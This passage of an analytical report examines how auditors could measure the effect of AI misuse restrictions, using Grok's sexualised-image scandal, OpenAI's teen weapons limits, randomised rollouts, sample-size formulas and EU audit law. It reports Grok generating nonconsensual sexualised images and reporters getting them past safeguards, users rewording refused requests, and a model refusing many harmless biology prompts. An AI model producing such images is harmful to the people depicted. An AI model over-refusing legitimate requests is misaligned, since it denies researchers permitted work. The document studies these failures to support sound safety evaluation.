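Neither the paywall on X nor the block of 14 January applied to Grok's separate app, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. CIR found that the website didn't require a login. If sexualised images fell on X and stayed level on the app, the restrictions would be a more plausible cause of the fall than a general loss of interest. Comparing only people who were already paying before 9 January would largely remove the paywall's effect and help isolate the block's.

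Only xAI could make this comparison properly, because images on the app and website are private unless users share them. It would need to apply the same classifier to both services and ideally link the accounts of people who used both. Displacement from X to the app would inflate the estimate, so the analyst should also report the combined total for both services. AI Forensics' finding that explicit material was plentiful on 19 January doesn't establish displacement, because the group had no earlier count made in the same way.

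Trends on the two services may also have differed for reasons unrelated to the restrictions. Much of the appeal on X was replying publicly to a stranger's photograph, and that fad could fade while private use continued to grow. AI Forensics found that the material on the website and app was far more explicit than on X, so the two groups of users may have wanted different things.

### Countries with and without extra limits

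X also applied further restrictions in places "where such content is illegal" but did not name the places, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. If X published the list and the dates, an analyst could estimate the effect of these extra limits by comparing users there with users elsewhere. The comparison could not measure the effect of the paywall or the edit block, which applied to users everywhere.

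An analyst could also use the national blocks. Malaysia and Indonesia cut off Grok three days after the paywall and two days before the edit block, and Malaysia later lifted its ban, as did the Philippines. The analyst could check each country's daily requests for a fall when its ban began and a rise when it ended. A rise would be especially useful because fading novelty cannot explain it. However, governments may have lifted their bans because they believed X's safeguards were working, and if they were right, the safeguards would hold down any rise.

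Location data would be a weakness in either comparison. Some users will have hidden their country with a VPN. CIR looked up the 20 most prolific accounts in its sample and found no location for four of them. Another appeared to be in the United States but had connected through X's Russian app. Users' locations also don't show where the victims live. A ban in Malaysia does not stop someone in Brazil from digitally undressing a Malaysian woman in a photograph, so a study of harm to a country's residents would need data on who was in the pictures.

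### What the restrictions probably achieved

Tests show that the tool could still be abused after the January restrictions. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes an investigation in which nine Reuters reporters obtained such images. In June, *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported new research with a similar result. These tests reveal gaps in the safeguards but don't measure how often people exploited them. A restriction that stopped 95 percent of abusive requests would still fail a test in which reporters kept trying until something worked.

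The public evidence is strongest for what Grok posted on X. By mid-January it was almost certainly posting far fewer images of people in minimal attire than at New Year, because their share had dropped from about half to below a tenth and, according to Conger and colleagues, the paywall had significantly reduced the total number of images. The paywall very probably caused part of this decline, because it cut off most of the accounts that had been making images, and it is very unlikely that all of those users lost interest on the same day.

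The block also seems to have worked against requests for bikinis, its most obvious target. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored these requests afterwards, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Abuse on X still continued into late March, in about one of every 33 conversations in which Grok made an image. The published figures are not enough to calculate a percentage reduction for either restriction, or to determine whether abuse fell at all once the website and app are included.

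## Which corrections an AI deployment audit can use

xAI had or could have collected much of the data missing from the Grok case, such as daily counts of abusive images for each account. An auditor with access to a provider's records could therefore try the methods that epidemiologists used to study lockdowns.

1. The provider records what triggered each restriction, including the inputs to the decision.
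2. The auditor can measure everything that influenced both the restriction and later misuse.
3. At each level of past misuse, the provider restricted some accounts and not others.
4. The provider measured misuse in the same way throughout.
5. Restricting some users does not change how much others misuse the service.
6. Therefore, the auditor can estimate the restriction's effect from the provider's records.

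The conclusion follows if all five premises are true, but how many of them are true depends heavily on the kind of restriction.

### Testing the premises

An automated rule leaves a better record of its trigger than human judgement does, because the provider can store the score that set it off. OpenAI, for example, leaves room for judgement in its criteria for telling the police about violent users, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. This is sensible, but an auditor can't reconstruct the rule unless reviewers write down their reasons. Abraham and colleagues similarly want panels of experts, not automatic count-based triggers, to decide what phase an AI harm has reached and so which measures suit it. Product-wide restrictions probably have the poorest records, since executives may be reacting to news coverage, legal advice and internal figures at once.

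An auditor's best advantage over an epidemiologist is having more information about common causes. The auditor can read the conversations that a reviewer read before banning an account, whereas an epidemiologist can't look up why a county's residents were frightened in March 2020. Suppose two accounts have the same risk score, and the reviewer bans only the one whose owner keeps mentioning a former partner. An auditor who sees only the scores will treat the accounts as equally dangerous and will probably underestimate what the ban achieved, but one with the whole file can adjust for the difference. Files still omit users' offline lives and their use of other services, which matters if reviewers acted on an outside tip.

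Overlap is often missing because strict automatic thresholds and changes that apply to everyone at once remove it. But a provider can create overlap by choosing at random which accounts to restrict first. Governments rarely randomized lockdowns in this way.

Consistent measurement is also unusual, because the provider that restricts misuse decides how hard to look for it. If the provider has kept its old conversations, the auditor can run the same classifier on conversations from before and after the restriction. This doesn't help when the restriction shortens conversations. Suppose a user would have sent six threatening messages, but a new safeguard ends the chat after the third. The count halves, although the user may be just as dangerous. Counting the users who send threatening messages, instead of the messages, avoids this error.

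The assumption that users don't affect one another is the hardest to defend. Users trade workarounds, and one person may have several accounts. When OpenAI bans a user, it tries to find and ban their other accounts. An auditor could use the same links between accounts to treat all of a person's accounts as one unit.

| Restriction | Most suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit above a risk score | Comparing accounts just above and below the threshold | Applies only near the threshold |
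| Ban after human review | Weighting accounts by their recorded past | Reviewers' unrecorded reasons |
| Change for all users on one day | Interrupted time series | No comparison group, and other changes in the same weeks |
| Introduction in random order | Comparing accounts that have the restriction with those still waiting | Users who share accounts or workarounds |

The argument therefore works reasonably well for restrictions on individual accounts, but it usually fails for a change to the whole product unless the provider staggers the rollout.

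### Imitation and independent misuse

Epidemic models assume that each case can cause more cases, and some AI misuse spreads this way. Grok posted the pictures it altered in public threads, where anyone who saw one could ask for another. But a fraudster who privately asks a chatbot for a phishing email doesn't prompt other users to do the same.

Let M be the number of cases of misuse this week, a the number that will arise independently next week, and r the number of new cases that each current case inspires. Next week's total is then a + rM. If r is above 1, misuse grows exponentially until something stops it. If r is below 1, misuse settles at a/(1 − r). With a = 20 and r = 0.8, for example, it settles at 100 cases a week.

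Now suppose a filter blocks 30 percent of attempts, and blocked attempts inspire nobody. Misuse settles where

M = 0.7 × (20 + 0.8M),

which is about 32 cases. The filter has reduced misuse by 68 percent, because it also prevents the imitations that the blocked cases would have inspired. If all 100 cases had arisen independently, misuse would have fallen by only 30 percent.

An experiment that randomised individual accounts would miss most of this benefit. If the provider filtered a random half of accounts, and both halves saw the same posts, the filtered half would settle at about 22 cases a week and the other half at about 31, again a reduction of 30 percent. To estimate the effect of filtering everyone, the provider would have to randomise whole communities that rarely see one another's posts, such as speakers of different languages.

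Bursts of misuse are weak evidence of imitation, because a news story can give thousands of people the same idea on the same day. Better evidence would be that users who happened to see an abusive post later wrote more abusive posts than similar users who did not. On a private chatbot, r is probably close to zero for most kinds of misuse, apart from jailbreaks that people share on forums. Would-be attackers may imitate earlier attackers, but they are not copying other people's private chats. When users' misuse is independent, the auditor can compare its rate between groups directly, without reproduction numbers or estimates of immunity.

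### A provider's advantages and handicaps

A health department learns of an infection days or weeks later, if at all, whereas an AI provider can log every request with its time, account and model version. The provider may also know the exact rule behind a restriction, because the rule is software, and it can easily apply the rule to randomly chosen accounts.

AI deployment audits are difficult because users adapt, the worst harms are rare, and products change constantly. OpenAI expanded its alerts to parents in July 2026, launched a teenage version of ChatGPT in August and announced further limits in October. A before-and-after comparison for any one of these changes would also pick up the effects of the others. Randomisation removes this problem if both groups use the same model version, although the effect may change with the next version. Adaptation is harder to handle, because users may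 keep finding workarounds after the trial ends.

An auditor is probably in a better position than the researchers who studied lockdowns when the misuse is common, such as spam or sexualised images. The auditor may be in a worse position when the misuse is rare and catastrophic, because even perfect logs contain too few cases. Outside data add cases slowly. Media reports of self-driving car incidents reached the database that Abraham and colleagues used after an average delay of 170 days.

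### Planning the audit before the restriction

Suppose a provider plans to stop suspicious accounts from writing emails in bulk, because some of them are sending phishing emails. A classifier gives each account a risk score from 0 to 1.

The provider should begin by giving the auditor a dated document that states which score triggers a restriction, who can make exceptions, which outcome will count as success, and when the auditor will measure it. Otherwise the provider could later pick whichever outcome happened to improve.

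It then randomises a short delay or a threshold. For example, it could immediately restrict every account that scores above 0.9 and hold a lottery for accounts between 0.8 and 0.9, so that half lose bulk email at once and the other half two weeks later. The two halves then differ only by chance. The auditor should keep each account in the group the lottery assigned it to, even if its owner later wins an appeal, because owners who win appeals are probably less dangerous than the rest.

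In the delayed group, the filter should run silently and log what it would have blocked. Suppose it would have blocked 1,000 requests, of which 700 were fraudulent and 300 were legitimate, such as a sports club's newsletter. The log shows how many legitimate requests the filter would block, but not how many fraudulent emails it would prevent, because blocked fraudsters may try again. If fraudsters in the restricted group still get 400 of their 700 blocked emails by requesting them one at a time, the restriction prevents only 300.

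To measure misuse, the auditor draws random samples from all conversations in both groups, including those that nobody reported and no classifier flagged. The labellers should not know which group a conversation came from. An automated labeller should be tested before it is used. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested three families of AI models as judges of biology answers edited in known ways. When the models scored several criteria together, they identified the direction of the change only 36 to 59 percent of the time, below the required 90 percent. In a follow-up experiment, asking about one criterion at a time raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, and replacing a continuous score with ordered categories raised it by 11.

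The auditor can check the method with placebo dates, repeating the analysis as if the restriction had begun on various earlier dates, when its effect must have been zero. At the 5 percent level, about one date in 20 will produce a significant result by chance. If eight in 20 do, the results reflect something other than the restriction.

The auditor should also check outcomes that the restriction shouldn't affect. Limits on bulk email shouldn't change how often people ask for help with malware, so if those requests also fall by 20 percent in the restricted group, the lottery or the measurement is faulty. Fraudulent text messages are a poor choice for this check because people who can't send phishing emails may turn to them. The auditor should measure those messages separately, as displacement.

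### How many conversations to label

Let p₁ be the share of conversations that involve misuse in the unrestricted group, and p₂ the share in the restricted group. The usual standard is 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. Each group then needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

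labelled conversations, where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. If misuse occurs in one conversation in 1,000 and the restriction reduces it by 30 percent, then p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.0007, and n is about 148,000. If misuse occurs in one conversation in a million, n is about 148 million.

In both cases the auditor has to find about 148 instances of misuse in the unrestricted group and 104 in the restricted one. Rarer misuse only means that the labellers must read more conversations to find them. At one minute per conversation, labelling both groups would take one person about two and a half working years in the first case and 2,500 in the second.

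The formula assumes that conversations are independent and labels are perfect. Conversations from one account tend to be alike, so randomising accounts requires a larger sample. With ten conversations per account and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 215,000 per group. Labelling errors can increase it more. If labellers mistake one harmless conversation in 1,000 for misuse, about half of the apparent cases in the unrestricted group are false. The measured reduction then shrinks from 30 to 15 percent, and each group needs about 320,000 conversations even if they are independent.

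A classifier can greatly reduce the number of conversations an auditor has to label. Suppose each group has a million conversations, the unrestricted group has 1,000 cases of misuse, and the classifier flags 10,000 conversations that include 800 of them. Labelling about 1,700 flagged conversations per group would be enough to detect a 30 percent fall in flagged misuse. But if users learn to evade the classifier, their misuse will move to the 990,000 conversations it didn't flag. The auditor therefore still needs a random sample of those, and a small sample will reveal only a large shift.

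### When is it wrong to delay a safeguard?

Withholding a safeguard from half of a company's users to estimate its effect seems wrong if the company expects the safeguard to work. The people at risk are often third parties, such as someone whose photograph a stranger alters, and they never agreed to take part in an experiment.

In the sample-size calculation, the unrestricted group has 148 cases of misuse and would have had 104 with the restriction, so the experiment allows about 44 preventable cases. That number is nearly the same whether misuse occurs in one conversation in 1,000 or one in a million, but it is higher if the auditor labels only some of the conversations in the trial. An auditor could easily justify allowing 44 extra spam emails to learn whether a safeguard works, but not 44 extra assaults.

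The best reply to the objection is that companies often introduce safeguards in phases anyway. If engineers can turn on a safeguard for only a tenth of accounts each day, choosing the order by lottery adds no delay. It is also fairer than starting with the customers who complain the loudest. But if the provider can tell which accounts are most dangerous, restricting them first would prevent more harm than a lottery, so only the remaining accounts should enter the lottery. Restrictions can also do harm by blocking legitimate questions or driving users to a service with weaker safeguards, so it isn't certain that a delay makes people worse off. That uncertainty is partly why the experiment is worth doing.

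Deliberately delaying a restriction is indefensible if the harm is grave, the provider has good reason to think the restriction would prevent it, and the provider can practically act now. Clear examples are an image tool that produces sexual pictures of children and an account whose owner seems to be planning an attack. The provider should then restrict immediately and accept a weaker estimate of the effect. It can still randomise the wording of its refusals, as Ahmia did with its warnings, or test an additional measure on borderline accounts. If it later decides to relax the restriction, it can do so in random order, as the Norwegian researchers did with gyms. In any trial that delays a measure for some accounts, an independent committee should be able to end the delay early if serious cases accumulate among them.

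### OpenAI's limits on weapons answers for teenagers

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems that they could misuse. The limits apply even when a question appears harmless, according to *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. OpenAI announced several other changes at the same time.

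| Users | Change |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Less detail about past mass attacks; an automatic end to chats that show a fixation on violence, with a possible pause of the account after several such chats |
| Anyone whose recent chats show warning signs of violence | More cautious answers where people could misuse the information |
| Users whom OpenAI believes to be under 18 | No practical information about weapons and security systems that they could misuse, even without signs of violent intent |

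Press reports of the announcement don't identify a rise in misuse or a numerical threshold that triggered the limits, though Reuters mentions growing scrutiny of AI companies. By early September, OpenAI faced 30 new lawsuits over its alleged role in a school massacre in Tumbler Ridge, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had helped users plan violent attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The timing suggests that the lawsuits may have contributed to the decision. If they did, the trigger was a mixture of past harm and publicity, which would make a before-and-after comparison unreliable.

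The rule also misses some teenagers. OpenAI estimates age from signals such as behaviour, and adults whom it wrongly treats as teenagers can prove their age through a verification company, Constantin reports. It is harder to correct the error when OpenAI treats a teenager as an adult. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the non-profit Common Sense Media, found that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version over many days, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Suppose 40 percent of teenage users have such accounts, and the new limits halve misuse on the accounts that OpenAI recognises as teenage. Misuse among all teenagers would then fall by 30 percent, or by less if teenagers with adult accounts misuse ChatGPT more than the others.

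Adults could serve as a comparison group because the weapons limits don't apply to them. Changes that applied to everyone would cancel out if they affected adults and teenagers equally, but they may not. Teenagers' use of ChatGPT also probably changes more than adults' does when schools close in December.

A better comparison is between users whose estimated ages fall just on either side of the cutoff. Those on the teenage side also get other safeguards, so the auditor should compare the gap at the cutoff before and after the new limits. Suppose users just inside the teenage group received 10 percent fewer risky answers about weapons than those just outside it before the change, and 40 percent fewer after it. If the older safeguards' effect stayed the same, the new limits reduced such answers by a third (0.60/0.90 = 0.67).

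Introducing the safeguards in random order would be better still. OpenAI said they would begin to roll out over the following weeks, which might have left time for a lottery among recognised teenage accounts with no warning signs. A few weeks' delay seems defensible only for those accounts, since hardly any of their owners will be planning violence. The auditor could measure how often ChatGPT still gives the restricted information, how often teenagers reword their questions to get it, and how many legitimate questions it refuses.

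Actual violence is too rare to be a trial's main outcome, and even police referrals are scarce. OpenAI made about 200 in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose they had all come from accounts in a trial, and restricting half the accounts would have cut that half's referrals by 30 percent, from 100 to 70. The trial would have had about a 63 percent chance of detecting the difference. If only a tenth of the referrals concerned teenagers, the chance of detecting the same percentage cut among them would have been about 11 percent.

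Referrals are also an ambiguous measure of violence. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its claim that it had disrupted violent plots. In one, Brazilian police arrested a farmer they accused of discussing plans to kill his son. The farmer was held for 54 days and then released with an electronic tag, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty, so it is unknown whether OpenAI prevented a murder. The new power to end chats automatically could also reduce referrals by cutting off conversations before they reveal enough to justify one.

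OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and another every six months after that. It is supposed to discuss how well the safeguards work and include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo points out that the company hasn't listed any metrics. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no number of chats ended or accounts paused, no error rate for the age estimates and no definition of warning signs.

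The first report will cover at least four months before the weapons limits began and at most two months after, so a six-month total would mix the two periods. To support an estimate of the limits' effect, the report would need weekly rates of misuse by age group, taken from labelled random samples, and the dates on which each safeguard reached each group. If it contains only referrals, bans and selected cases, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to tell whether the limits worked.

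### Benchmark tests and field effects

A benchmark test sends a fixed set of prompts to a system and counts how often its safeguards respond correctly. A field effect is the change in what real users do and in the resulting harm. The Youth AI Safety Institute used more than 4,000 prompts to run a benchmark before and after OpenAI launched its teenage version of ChatGPT on 18 August, and it calls the launch a natural experiment. Repeating the same prompts prevents a change in users from distorting the comparison, but it can't show how real teenagers responded to the new version.

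After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer testers to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it, which is good evidence of a gap in the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the tests did not reflect how its protections for teenagers work. The Institute itself found that discussing suicidal thoughts on more than a dozen new accounts triggered no alerts to parents, whereas accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did trigger them. Tests on new accounts may therefore reveal little about how ChatGPT protects teenagers who have used it for a year, though they do show that a new user in crisis may get no help.

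Mahato's study of biology assistants reveals a different problem, which is that a benchmark can credit the wrong safeguard. A request first reaches the provider's model, which may refuse it. If the model drafts an answer, an added filter can let it through, attach a warning, redact it or refuse. Let P equal 1 if the model refuses and 0 otherwise, and let D equal 1 if the filter intervenes on a draft. The whole system intervenes when

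I = P + (1 − P)D

equals 1. Mahato measured selectivity, which is the intervention rate on risky prompts minus the rate on matched harmless ones.

Two of six combinations of model and filter passed the study's main test, with selectivity of 51.1 and 55.3 percentage points. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 55.3 points without a filter. The model refused all 47 risky prompts, so neither filter ever received one. One filter left selectivity unchanged, and the other lowered it by 4.3 points because it intervened on harmless requests. An auditor who looked only at the final answers would have credited the filters with the model's refusals.

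The model also refused 21 of the 47 harmless prompts. In a later test on 104 new pairs of prompts, the two combinations intervened on 40 and 30 percent of the harmless prompts, well above the study's limit of 20 percent. A safeguard can therefore be highly selective and still place a heavy burden on legitimate researchers. Mahato doesn't claim that any of the safeguards reduced biological risk, because the study didn't measure real-world outcomes.

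To estimate a safety filter's effect in the field from a benchmark, an auditor needs to know what people do after a refusal. Suppose a filter blocks 90 percent of dangerous requests in a test, but half of the people it blocks succeed by rewording, and 30 percent of the others find the answer elsewhere. The filter prevents 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 31.5 percent of the people who make such requests from getting the information. Few of those people may have intended to use it, so this figure does not establish how much harm the filter prevents. Benchmarks cannot replace a field estimate where one is feasible, but they are useful for finding gaps before a release and may be the only practical test for extremely rare harms.

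### What European law lets auditors see

The EU's Digital Services Act provides the strongest rights of access. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings it under the Act's strictest rules. ChatGPT search had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, well above the 45 million threshold for designation. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI must commission an independent audit at least once a year and respond to the auditor's recommendations. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

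The Act requires companies to give these auditors access to all relevant data and premises and to answer their questions. Regulators can also demand data, and vetted researchers can request it to study systemic risks and the effects of measures against them. An auditor could therefore reasonably ask what triggered a restriction, on what dates the company introduced it, and for a random sample of conversations, subject to privacy rules.

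The duties apply to ChatGPT's search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*), but it is unclear how far they extend to an answer about weapons that ChatGPT writes without searching the web. The audits check whether a company has complied with its obligations, and the Act doesn't require it to introduce safeguards in random order or keep a comparison group.

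The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, if necessary with access to its source code. The Act does not give private auditors a general right to see usage logs. Its voluntary code of practice calls for monitoring after release and for giving independent evaluators access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. Such access is more useful for benchmarking a model with and without a safeguard than for estimating what users do.

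An auditor who wants a field estimate will therefore usually need to secure the provider's cooperation before the restriction begins. Once a restriction covers every account, even an auditor with complete access to the logs has no comparison group.
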